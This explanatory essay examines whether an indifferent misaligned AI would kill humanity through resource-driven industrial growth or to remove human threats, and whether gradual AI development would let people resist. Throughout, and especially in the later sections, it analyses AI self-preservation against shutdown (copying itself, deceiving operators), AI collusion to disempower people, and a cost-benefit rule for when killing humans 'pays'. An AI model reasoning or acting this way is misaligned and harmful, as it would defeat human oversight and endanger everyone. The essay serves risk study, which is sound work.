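# Would a misaligned AI wipe out humanity for resources, and would a gradual transition let people resist?

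## The two arguments and the terms they use

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause the death of every human being. In the best-known argument for taking it seriously, an AI ends up with a goal that its developers never intended and gathers matter and energy to serve that goal. Even if the AI doesn't hate people, they die because their bodies contain useful material, because they depend on a habitat that it ruins, or because they could interfere. The usual reply is that AI abilities grow step by step, so people would first see the danger in systems too weak to do great harm and would have years to repair, regulate or switch off the dangerous ones. The argument depends on whether a powerful AI that cared nothing for people would wipe them out, and the reply depends on whether a gradual approach to such an AI would give people the chance to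 stop it.

Written out as premises, the indifference argument runs as follows:

1. Some future AI will pursue goals that its developers did not intend, and those goals will give no weight to whether people live.
2. Whatever the goals are, more matter, energy and computing power will help to achieve them, and so will the removal of anyone who could interfere.
3. The AI will be powerful enough to take what it can use, against human opposition.
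4. People cannot survive the taking, because they need their bodies, farmland, air and water.
5. Sparing people would cost the AI something and gain it nothing.
6. Therefore people die, and probably all of them.

The gradualist argument starts from the pace of development:

1. AI abilities will rise over years, with no sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable.
2. Systems too weak to take over will already misbehave in ways that people can see.
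3. People will understand what the misbehaviour means for stronger systems.
4. They will have the time and the will to respond.
5. The remedies that they find will go on working as the systems improve.
6. Therefore no misaligned AI ever gets the power to take over.

If the gradualist argument is right, AI will either have no unintended goals or lack the power to act on them. This leaves the rest of the indifference argument unaffected. Someone can believe that an all-powerful indifferent AI would kill everyone and also that no such AI will ever exist. A slow arrival also doesn't, by itself, make an AI care about people.

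In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) set out a more careful version of the indifference argument. Their first premise is that people will specify values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" resist formal definition. A badly specified goal then gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can dismantle almost anything for resources. Enough disruption kills people, and because people would probably object to milder disruption too, the AI has a reason to remove them in advance. The last premise is that restraints fail against a sufficiently powerful agent, which could work through people and organizations, build tools or copies of itself, dismantle the restraint, or do something nobody foresaw. Casual versions of the argument tend to skip this last premise, but it is the one the gradualist can best challenge, because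 years of practice with weaker systems might produce better restraints.

### The basic terms

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Turner (2022) argues in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that an AI may well know what people want, but that this knowledge does not give it the goal of fulfilling their wishes. This answers a common objection, that a clever enough AI would know what people meant. Similarly, if a call centre pays its staff for every call they close, some will hang up on difficult callers even though they know what the manager wanted.

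An aligned AI could still be dangerous if a malicious owner misused it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that an AI with the robust goal of saving people from harm would not drive them extinct, but an AI that faithfully served a malicious owner would pursue that owner's ends.

An indifferent AI is a misaligned AI that gives no weight, for or against, to whether people live. It is like a homeowner who kills worms while digging a foundation, without having any view about worms. A misaligned AI might have picked up even a little regard for people along with its unintended goals, in which case it would not be indifferent.

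Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means, such as resources, self-preservation and power, serve most final goals, which are goals an agent pursues for their own sake. Three students who hope to become a nurse, a painter and a farmer have different final goals, but savings and good health will help all of them. Philosophers disagree about how many final goals the claim covers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several definitions. Adam Bales and colleagues define it in terms of subgoals useful for "a wide variety" of final goals, while Richard Ngo and Bales use a definition that covers "almost any final goal".

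Turner proved a version of it for Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In a range of such models, most reward functions have an optimal policy (a best possible rule for choosing actions) that keeps options open and avoids shutdown. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one final state and staying on gives a choice of nine others. If a goal is a random ranking of the ten states, shutdown will come first one time in ten, so nine goals in ten favour staying on. It is unclear how much this reveals about real AI systems, because developers do not pick goals at random. Turner also extended the result from perfect decision-makers to a wider class of decision procedures. But *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory general formalization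 of the claim that power is a convergent goal. It mentions one philosopher, Gallow, who accepts that some goals are convergent but does not count power-seeking among them.

An agent can also find power useful without trying to take over the world. Most people pursue money at some point in their lives, but few want to dominate the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* therefore treats the claim that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree as a separate, much stronger claim that needs a correspondingly strong argument. The indifference argument depends on that stronger claim. A weaker claim still has some practical force. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power by default, developers about to release an AI should not be extremely confident that it will be an exception.

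An AI takeover happens when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the future. It is like a family firm's hired manager gaining control of the accounts, the contracts and the board, until the owners' votes change nothing. One route to takeover is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to defeat all opposition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes writers who expect a state to gain such a lead by building superintelligence first and keeping it under control. In the indifference argument, the AI itself gains the lead.

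Superintelligence here means an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days or months, while a gradual one lasts years or longer and gives people more time to prepare. Rendall and colleagues allow that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt. They also describe how it might develop too quickly for that, with AI systems helping to build better AI systems in an accelerating cycle. The gradualist argument depends on how people use the time they get, and above all on warning incidents, which are harmful or unauthorized acts by an AI that show people a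 danger without causing a catastrophe.

### Extinction, mass death and disempowerment

Extinction means every human dies. Mass death means very many die but some survive. A disaster that killed 99 percent of the world's roughly eight billion people would leave about 80 million alive, close to the population of Germany. Disempowerment means people lose control over their future, whether or not they survive.

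Turner sketches one way humanity could be disempowered without anyone having to die. Thousands of narrow machine-learning systems compete for people's money and attention, as Facebook already does, until they are difficult or impossible to remove and humanity has in effect lost control of its future. In his other sketch, AI agents collude and take power and resources from people. Humanity loses control in that scenario too, and Turner does not specify how many people survive.

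Summaries of the debate often don't distinguish extinction from disempowerment. Amadori and colleagues use "extinction doctrine" to mean the view that superintelligence will escape human control and cause either extinction or permanent disempowerment. The term covers even people who expect humanity to live on comfortably under AI rule. Rendall and colleagues word the risk more carefully, saying that people could lose control of their future to far more intelligent agents and that this loss could endanger their survival.

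The difference affects what counts as evidence. An experiment in which an AI resists shutdown is evidence about takeover, but it doesn't show what an AI would do with eight billion people after taking over. A good reason to think that some communities would survive a collapse of civilization is evidence against extinction, but not against mass death. The indifference argument is specifically about extinction, so it can fail while a very bad outcome remains likely. The gradualist argument is about preventing takeover, which would prevent all three outcomes to the extent that they result from a takeover.

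### Where the indifference argument comes from

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave an early example. In Turner's retelling, an AI tasked with proving a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computers, because more computation raises its chance of success. The AI may correctly predict that people would disapprove, but it ranks plans by the probability of a proof, so any plan that leaves resources for people ranks lower.

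The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro generalized the point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems of many designs would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their builders took specific steps to prevent it. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, illustrates the same reasoning with an AI whose only task is to calculate digits of pi, which would still have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate threats.

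Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, summed up the argument in a memorable slogan in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008): the AI neither hates nor loves you, but it can use your atoms for something else. The slogan is slightly misleading because human bodies make up a tiny part of the matter on Earth, and the argument can rest instead on the AI taking over human habitat or preventing human interference. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the reasoning at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), combining instrumental convergence with the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* credits Bostrom with the most influential defence of instrumental convergence.

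Bostrom's thesis concerns which goals can be combined with intelligence. It does not show that the AIs people build will have goals that give no weight to people. The indifference argument is therefore conditional, since its later steps describe what follows if an AI is both indifferent and powerful. Whether any AI will be either depends on how developers train their systems and what they do when training goes wrong.

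Kovarik and colleagues examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction, and they take no position on whether it is true. They call it a weak version because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimization and doesn't estimate how much optimization would be dangerous. They also doubt that formal models can settle it. A useful model would need an environment that the agent can take apart almost completely and something in it that stands for human extinction. It could not use concepts such as "harm" as built-in labels, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. But a rigorous proof would also require that experts can work out near-optimal strategies in the model, and each added piece of realism makes that harder.

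Turner, by contrast, gives a probability for the unconditional claim. He wrote in 2022 that there was about a 70 percent chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years. This figure does not follow from his theorems. He presented it as his opinion and said that he would not lay out the full case for it in the thesis.

### Both arguments in public debate

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the sources of disagreement about AI risk in the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show with many guests from the AI industry. They used language models to break the guests' remarks in 463 transcripts, from 2018 to April 2025, into premises and conclusions. Of 82 conclusions about extinction, 43 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral. The guests don't represent the public, and language models did the sorting, so the counts are best treated as a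 rough guide to which arguments influential people make.

A September 2026 revision includes a catalogue of 143 lines of reasoning about existential risk. The indifference argument appears in it almost step for step, made by twelve speakers in 14 separate chains of reasoning. Fewer speakers made the gradualist argument. Two argued that developers will learn at each stage and add guardrails. In another entry, two speakers argued that the slow construction of computing infrastructure gives society time to observe, debate and respond. Ten speakers argued that current progress offers no credible near-term path to superintelligence. That is a forecast about when the danger might arise, so it does not show that people could handle it. It may also be getting out of date, because the interviews go back to 2018, and Rendall and colleagues, writing in 2026, think the role of AI coding agents in AI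 engineering arguably marks an early stage of self-reinforcing improvement.

Three speakers suggested that indifference could be good for people, because advanced AIs might lose interest in them and leave them in peace. This works only if the AIs have no use for the resources people live on, and according to the indifference argument, they would. Another speaker argued that AI would depend on human infrastructure for a long time, so after a collapse of civilization the AI would stop running and some people would survive. This is an argument against extinction, but it doesn't rule out an enormous number of deaths.

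Confusion over terms clearly affects some of these exchanges, but it is hard to tell how many. In their first analysis, Truong and colleagues traced 17 percent of the disagreements about extinction to definitions, compared with the 4 percent they would expect from how often the speakers used definitional premises. In their larger, revised analysis, the share traced to definitions fell to 4 percent, slightly below the expected rate. The share involving causes and forecasts was more stable, at roughly two thirds of the root disagreements both times.

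One such dispute, central to the gradualist argument, is whether people can make AI safe through gradual improvement. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told Fridman that AI would improve incrementally and that society would improve its guardrails along the way, much as decades of small improvements made jet engines safe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people cannot control superintelligence, warned on the same show that a single failure could be irreversible. Turner accepts that people usually build a technology first and refine it later. Cars came before seat belts, and people died because of the delay, but humanity survived. He thinks this approach fails for extinction risks because nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

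## How industrial growth by an indifferent AI could kill people

An AI that took whatever it could use might kill people by burning living things or using them as material, taking over the land and water people live on, overheating the planet with its machines, or capturing sunlight before it reached Earth. These routes differ greatly in what the AI would gain and in how far its industry would have to grow.

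Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization in California, wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) for people who expect an indifferent AI to leave humanity alone. Much of his answer is that living things contain a lot of energy, and an AI that burned them could think, design and build a little sooner. He argues that its probes could then leave earlier and reach a few galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise put out of range.

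### Living matter as fuel and material

Burning everything alive would release about 1.9 × 10²² joules, which is the mass of carbon in living things multiplied by the energy released per kilogram. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimate that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, including about 450 billion in plants and 0.06 billion in people. *Towards a Physically Motivated Planetary Accounting Framework* (2019) uses an energy content of 35 million joules per kilogram of living matter. That is close to what a kilogram of pure carbon releases when burned, so it makes sense to apply it to the carbon alone.

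Earth absorbs an average of 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, according to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts over its whole surface. The energy in all living things therefore equals about 44 hours of absorbed sunlight, and the energy in all human bodies equals about 17 seconds. Bar-On and colleagues give their biomass total an uncertainty of 1.7-fold either way, so the figure for all life could be between one and three days. Some of that biomass would also be hard to reach, since most bacteria live deep underground.

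Soares gives a higher figure. He recalls that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on a square metre, though he warns that he is quoting from memory and hasn't done the calculation for years. His figure is too high by a factor of about five for the planet as a whole. It is closer for land, which holds 470 billion tonnes of the carbon in living things on 29 percent of the surface. Burning a square metre there would yield about five days' worth of sunlight on average, and more than ten in a dense forest.

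Burning the whole living world would release about as much energy as two days of sunlight, or about thirty years of humanity's current energy use. Early on, when an AI's economy was the size of today's, forests might be a convenient fuel. But their value would fall quickly as industry grew. An economy that used 600 times as much energy would burn through the whole living world in under three weeks.

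People are worth even less as building material. Human bodies weigh roughly 400 million tonnes in total, mostly water, which is about one part in 15 trillion of Earth's mass. The air contains some 15,000 times as much carbon. Soares's test is whether a thing contains more energy than it takes to get, and a forest easily does. But people are scattered, and they run, hide and fight, so a machine sent to collect them might use more energy than it brought back. An AI that had already processed everything easier might eventually use human bodies, but by then people would probably have died of other causes.

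Yudkowsky's slogan about atoms, taken literally, describes a weak motive for killing people. A stronger argument is that an AI could destroy the habitat people depend on without wanting anything from their bodies.

### Land and water

Human history shows how this can happen. Bar-On and colleagues report that people have roughly halved the total mass of plants on Earth since civilization began. The mass of wild land mammals has fallen about sevenfold since before the great extinctions of large animals. Hunters killed many of those animals on purpose, but many other creatures died because farmers wanted the land and didn't particularly care what lived there.

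Taking land would give an AI room for mines, factories, data centres and, above all, energy production. Suppose it ran on solar panels that delivered 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night (a fifth of 200 watts of sunlight). Generating as much power as humanity uses now, about 2 × 10¹³ watts, would take 500,000 square kilometres of panels, about the area of Spain. If power output doubled four times, the panels would cover nearly as much ground as the Sahara. After five doublings they would match the world's cropland, roughly 16 million square kilometres, and after eight they would cover about 128 million of the planet's 149 million square kilometres of land.

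An indifferent AI could start by putting solar panels in deserts, which are sunnier than cropland and have fewer people to object, and could float some at sea. So it might happen to leave most farms alone for the first four or five doublings. The remaining land that isn't farmed would run out within a few more doublings, and an AI that gives no weight to people would have no reason to spare the cropland.

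Industrial growth could use up water in much the same way. Many power stations and data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water. Removing all the heat from today's energy use this way would take about 260 cubic kilometres of water a year. After four doublings of energy use, it would take around 4,000 cubic kilometres, about as much as people now withdraw from rivers, lakes and wells for all purposes. After seven, it would take most of the water that the world's rivers carry to the sea. These figures are upper limits, because an AI could cool its machines with seawater or air. Local shortages would begin much earlier, though, and the river valleys that offer industry cheap power and flat ground are also home to a great many people.

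Pollution could do damage before either land or water ran short. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on Soares's post, thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a more plausible danger to Earth's climate than machines surrounding the Sun. For example, if people or AIs doubled the rate of burning fossil fuels every year, six doublings would release about ninety years' worth of carbon dioxide at today's rate. That is nearly twice what people have released from fossil fuels in all of history. It would warm the planet by about another 1.5 °C, based on the usual estimate of 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. People would suffer, and poorer people most, but humanity would survive that much warming. Clean energy would prevent these emissions, but the machines themselves would still give off heat.

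### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that a machine uses ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put humanity's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, which is equivalent to the steady 2 × 10¹³ watts cited above. Averaged over Earth's surface, this is 0.04 watts per square metre. That hardly matters today compared with the 2.7 watts per square metre that human greenhouse gases add, but it would matter a great deal if energy use grew several hundredfold.

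Earth's temperature is steady when the planet radiates as much energy to space as it takes in. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature in kelvins. If machines add heat equal to a fraction *f* of the sunlight Earth absorbs, the temperature settles at (1 + *f*)^¼ times its old value. If *f* is a tenth, the temperature rises by about 2.4 percent. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvins, so the rise is about 6 °C. Balbi and Lingam apply the same rule to the average surface temperature of 288 kelvins, which gives about 7 °C.

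A tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 600 times what humanity uses. Energy use would have to double slightly more than nine times to reach that level. That would take about nine years if it doubled every year, or about 92 years if it doubled every ten. At the roughly 2 percent annual growth of the industrial era, it would take more than three centuries, which is why people have had little cause to worry about waste heat so far.

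The next table uses the surface version of the rule, starting from today's energy use.

| Warming from waste heat | New heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings of energy use | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1.4% | 6.4 | 6 | 64 |
| 7 °C | 10% | 9.2 | 9 | 92 |
| 12 °C | 18% | 10.1 | 10 | 101 |
| 42 °C | 72% | 12.1 | 12 | 121 |

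Balbi and Lingam cite a set of simulations which found that a rapid temperature rise of about 6 °C might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. They write that heat stress from a rise of 10 to 12 °C could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. A rise of 42 °C would bring the average surface temperature to 57 °C, around the point where a planet like Earth starts losing its water to space.

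With yearly doublings, the surface would become too hot for anyone to live in the open only about three years after harvests collapsed, so survivors of the first few degrees of warming would have little time to adapt. If warming stopped at 7 or even 12 °C, billions of people could die while others survived near the poles or in cooled shelters. There is therefore a good case that nine doublings would cause mass death, but the case for extinction requires about twelve, or some further cause.

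The calculation is crude, and its errors go in both directions. It leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which is itself a greenhouse gas, so Balbi and Lingam treat their temperatures as underestimates. When they checked the rule against detailed climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in the simulations. But the calculation also leaves out the oceans, which would delay the warming. A full year of heat at the ten percent level would warm the top 70 metres of the sea by almost 4 °C, but would warm the ocean by less than a tenth of a degree if spread through its whole depth. The lag at the surface would be years rather than centuries, so it would help a little with a doubling time of one year and even less with a doubling time of ten.

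The source of the energy also affects how much it heats the planet. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it is new heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that the surface beneath them would have reflected back to space. Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, so in Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, a perfectly black panel adds only about 30 percent as much heat as a reactor that supplies the same energy.

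Real solar panels narrow the gap in heating between solar and fusion power. A black panel that turns a fifth of the light into electricity absorbs five units of sunlight for every unit of electricity. The ground would have absorbed 3.5 of those units of sunlight anyway, so the panel adds 1.5 units of heat. A fusion plant that turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity would add 2.5. Solar power therefore heats the planet less for the same amount of electricity, but it takes up more land. The sunlight reaching Earth also limits how much energy panels can collect, while fusion has no natural ceiling.

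The AI would have its own reason to limit the heat at some point, since chips and motors also need cooling. But many machines work at temperatures that would kill wheat and people, so the AI's limit could easily be far higher than the limit people need.

### How fast robot industry could double

The years in that table depend entirely on the doubling time, and nine doublings in nine years would be far faster than any large economy has ever grown. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) asks whether such growth is physically possible. He considers an economy in which robots and computers have replaced every human worker but technology has not otherwise improved. Growth then depends on how quickly factories, mines and machines can produce more of themselves.

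To answer the question, Binder uses government records of what 398 sectors of the US economy buy from one another. Steelmaking uses ore, coal and electricity, a machine shop uses steel and electronics, and a new factory uses concrete and machines. He adds the equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out, then calculates the fastest growth the whole system could sustain if it reinvested everything it made.

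With free labour and plants running as they do now, output would double in 1.1 years. Including the cost of the robots, at $30,000 each, and of the computers that run them raises this to 1.2 years. Running every plant around the clock, as in wartime, speeds growth, while poorer ores, costlier energy and construction delays slow it. With all of these included, the doubling time is still about 1.2 years, or nine months if the machines never stop. If the economy also set aside goods for people to consume, the doubling time would be between 1.2 and 2.2 years. An indifferent AI has no reason to set anything aside, so the faster figures fit its case better.

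Most economists expect AI to add no more than a few percentage points to annual growth. Binder replies that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and says they may be right. He therefore estimates what a fully automated economy could do, without predicting when or whether anyone will build one. He also finds that today's economy, with its many services and consumer goods, would need several years to reorganize around construction, metals and machinery.

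Applying Binder's doubling time nine times in a row is a stretch. The economy would then be about 500 times its present size, as would its energy use if the two grew in step. Binder calculates that just a fourfold increase in factories and equipment would largely use up the oil, pushing the economy towards solar or nuclear power and somewhat slower growth. His estimates for metal ores cover only the first several doublings. If all mining and drilling came to need twenty times as much equipment, the doubling time would rise to about four years, and the ninth doubling would come after nearly four decades. Better technology, which he also leaves out, could shorten the doubling time again.

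Robot makers are a long way from such speeds today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, published in April 2026, finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. Output cannot rise much above that trend until new factories open. Humanoid robots also need high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. The current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, about thirty times present output. If energy use also doubled every three years, waste heat would reach a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 28 years.

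Laws might also slow growth, as long as people could still enforce them. In an interview summarized in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. Taken together, the evidence makes a doubling time of one to four years a reasonable guess for a fully automated industry, though one-year doubling would be hard to sustain. The habitat argument works at either end of that range. It would eventually work with a ten-year doubling time too, but people would have decades to see what was happening.

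### Sunlight in space

Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's energy, which would limit an AI that kept growing there. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and less than one part in two billion of that reaches Earth. In the 1960s, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might surround its star with collectors to capture nearly all of its light. Writers on AI call this a Dyson sphere, although the usual design is a swarm of separate satellites. Soares argues that an AI that built one would freeze the living world, even if it had no use for plants.

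Even partial coverage could ruin farming. If collectors closer to the Sun blocked a tenth of Earth's light, the planet would cool by about 7 °C by the same fourth-power rule, somewhat more than the difference between the last ice age and the preindustrial climate. Full coverage would stop plants growing immediately and freeze the land within months. A few people might survive for a while near hot springs or nuclear reactors, growing crops under artificial light.

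But this route requires far more growth than the others. Humanity's energy use would have to double about 41 times to capture a tenth of the Sun's output, and about 44 times to capture all of it. If energy use doubled every year and industry stayed on Earth long enough for its waste heat to become deadly, the ice age would arrive about thirty years after that. This supports Christiano's view that industrial by-products deserve more attention than the Dyson sphere.

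Industry in space might not have to come later, though, because it could grow by a different path. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how machines could take Mercury apart to build the solar collectors. Each new collector would help power the mining of material for more. On their assumptions, the job would take 31 years, with most of the material moved in the last four, and people on Earth would notice almost no loss of sunlight until near the end. An AI that cared about them could leave a gap for Earth's light and lose very little solar energy, but an indifferent AI would have no motive to do so.

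### Why not go and mine asteroids?

One objection is that an AI might have little reason to use Earth's resources when the solar system offers so much. Asteroids contain metal and water, nobody lives on them, and robots can work in a vacuum. Industry on Earth can also double only about twelve times before its waste heat raises the surface temperature to 57 °C, so an AI with larger ambitions will have to move most of its machines into space anyway, and a far-sighted one might do so early.

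Soares replies that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the living world, and that abundant energy elsewhere doesn't make the energy here less useful. A resource is worth taking if the AI gains more from it than it uses up to get it.

The AI's first factories, power plants and launch sites will be on Earth because existing industry is there. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, nearly twice the energy released by burning a kilogram of carbon. People have known for decades that asteroids are rich in metal, but they still mine in Chile and Australia because the ore there is cheaper to reach. Ore on Earth would also be easier for an AI to reach at first, even if it found space travel much easier than people do.

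An AI might expand into space instead of using up Earth, but it is uncertain how long space would remain the better option. A small set of self-copying machines on the Moon or an asteroid could in principle grow into a large industry without many more launches. If industry on Earth had to double only two or three times to make that possible, the damage by then might be no worse than what people have already done to the planet. The greater danger would come later. While robots were scarce, each would go wherever it was most useful, which might well be the asteroid belt. Once there were trillions of them, the best sites elsewhere would fill up, and Earth's remaining land and metal would become worth using. The appeal of space is therefore a good reason to expect a delay, but it would protect people permanently only if the AI never wanted what is left on Earth.

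### What the argument needs

The AI's goal must keep rewarding additional resources. An AI that wanted to keep one bridge standing for a century might want some spare steel and a few guards, but a second continent of solar panels would add almost nothing to its chances of success. An AI that wanted to have as many of something as possible, or to be as certain as possible of achieving its goal, would always have a use for more resources. Instrumental convergence alone does not guarantee that an AI would have such a goal.

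It must also double nine times before anyone or anything stops it, and each doubling involves mines, power lines and factories that people can see from the air. The speed of growth affects whether people can respond more than it affects the final state of the planet. If the AI is already too powerful to challenge, doubling every ten years leads to the same heat as doubling every year.

Finally, the AI may have no reason to hold back. Even slight regard for people might be enough to make it spare them, since doing so would take only a tiny share of the resources it could eventually have. An AI with no rivals would also have little reason to hurry. Competition would give it one, because whoever expands faster ends up with more. In one of Binder's examples, two countries start out equal, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces twice as much as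 the second. Similarly, if two AIs were competing, either would fall behind by leaving farmland alone.

Christiano thinks such conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. He considers it possible but less likely that an AI would not care about people at all and would kill them incidentally for resources. Soares replied that he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would keep any fight over resources short. He also said his post covered only the case of a completely indifferent AI.

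## When an AI would kill people because they stand in its way

People can fight back against an AI by cutting the power to a data centre, bombing a factory or building another AI. So an AI that had no use for anything people own might still have a reason to kill them, and it might do so long before its industry had grown enough to ruin their habitat.

An AI that cares only slightly about people is also less likely to spare them if it sees them as a threat. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that a very small wish to keep people alive might protect them from industrial growth. But an AI in the middle of a takeover could lose everything, and that risk would probably outweigh the wish.

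### Why an AI might want people out of the way

The people who run an AI can switch it off, retrain it or delete it, and an AI is more likely to achieve most goals if it keeps running. But only a few people can switch off any particular AI, and it could avoid shutdown without killing them. It could copy itself to computers they don't control, persuade them that it is harmless, or become so useful that nobody wants to lose it. An AI might attack its operators, or soldiers sent to retake a data centre, to avoid being shut down, but that motive doesn't explain why it would kill eight billion people.

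Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humanity as a whole would threaten a superintelligence because people who had just built one could build another if left alone. People might have no chance against the first, but the second could be a serious rival to it. A company that buys out a competitor often makes the founders promise not to start a new one for much the same reason. The company can rely on courts to enforce the promise, but the AI would have to enforce it itself.

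People might also die because of a war between AIs, which Christiano considers the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. If industry doubled every year, an AI that stopped expanding its industry for a month to protect farmland would have about 6 percent less of it than a rival that kept going, which might decide a war between otherwise equal AIs.

An AI at war could also seize the land and power stations that people depend on, or attack people who work for the other side. In the Second World War, both sides bombed cities partly to stop the workers there from supplying enemy armies. People who allied with one AI for protection might become targets for another.

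Christiano's view depends on AIs failing to reach agreements. War destroys things both sides want, so AIs that could trust each other's promises would usually do better to divide the resources peacefully. A commenter in the same discussion thinks several competing groups of AIs would very likely coordinate to disempower people, as colonial powers did despite constantly fighting one another. Another commenter doubts that AIs would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people, since any set of rivals has reasons to cheat. If AIs did make peace, people would be safer from a war between them but could no longer play one AI off against another.

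Greenblatt points out that if an AI won only part of the power it wanted, people could remain a slight threat, and killing most of them might improve the AI's chances of keeping its power. Similarly, new kings often killed the old king's heirs when their own claim to the throne was weak. Christiano adds that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats.

### Killing or guarding

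Soares thinks an AI that saw people as a threat would find it easier to kill them than to guard them. To guard them, it would have to watch the whole world for attempts to build a rival, while clever people tried to deceive it. Otherwise, it would have to make all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand whatever superintelligence people built next.

One commenter replied to Soares that an AI civilization could guard every person with several superintelligent police officers, using little energy compared with the person's own body. The AIs would already have secure computers and robots everywhere else, so they would only need to make more. The same officers could also help run people's homes and control the technology around them.

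Rough arithmetic suggests that both claims could be true at different times. A human body uses about 100 watts. If guarding each person took ten times as much, guarding eight billion people would take 8 trillion watts, or about 40 percent of the energy that humanity uses today. That would be a large burden for an AI whose industry was the size of today's. After nine doublings of energy use, the same 8 trillion watts would be less than a tenth of one percent of the total. For an AI that captured all of the Sun's energy, they would be about two parts in 100 trillion.

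The AI might not need to watch most people, either. Building a rival superintelligence would probably take large data centres and advanced chips, which come from a small number of factories, and the AI could take control of those instead. Soares could reply that better methods might eventually let people build a rival with much less hardware. But the first AI would have been growing all that time, so the rival would start far behind.

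Christiano thinks the danger from people would hardly matter to a very powerful AI. He writes that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He offers these figures as rough judgements, without showing a calculation. They apply to an AI that has already won, not to one still fighting for control.

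### A rule for when killing pays

Killing pays if the threat it removes is worth more to the AI than everything it loses by killing:

threat removed > cost of killing + added risk of failure + human labour lost

The AI's main alternative to killing people is to guard them. Killing them would remove any danger they still posed under guard and free the resources used to guard them. But killing them would also use resources and might damage things the AI wants to keep. An attack might also provoke people, or other AIs, into destroying an AI they would otherwise have left alone.

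The table below applies the rule to three imaginary AIs. The numbers are invented, and 100 points is the value of fully achieving the AI's goal.

| The AI | Threat removed | Cost of killing | Added risk of failure | Human labour lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with no robots | 40 | 2 | 30 | 50 | Loses 42 |
| Middling, with its own robots | 20 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Gains 10 |
| Overwhelmingly strong | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Close to 0 |

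People threaten the weak AI because they could find and delete it. But an attack would probably fail and give the AI away. If it succeeded, the AI would soon lose electricity, with nobody left to restore it. This AI would do better to hide or make itself useful.

An AI of middling power has the most reason to kill people, because it can manage without them but they might still defeat it. It can keep its own factories and power stations running, though perhaps more slowly than with human help, and people still have armies and AIs of their own.

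An overwhelmingly strong AI would have little to gain from killing people who stand in its way. By Christiano's figures, removing the threat they pose would be worth less than a ten-millionth of a point. Killing them would also take almost no effort, so even a faint preference for or against human survival could decide whether it does.

The result for the middling AI is easy to reverse. If human help were worth 15 points to it, perhaps because it had human allies in important positions, killing people would leave it 2 points worse off. The rule therefore can't show that such an AI would kill people. It does suggest that the threat motive doesn't grow steadily as AIs become more powerful, and that it may be strongest in AIs of middling power.

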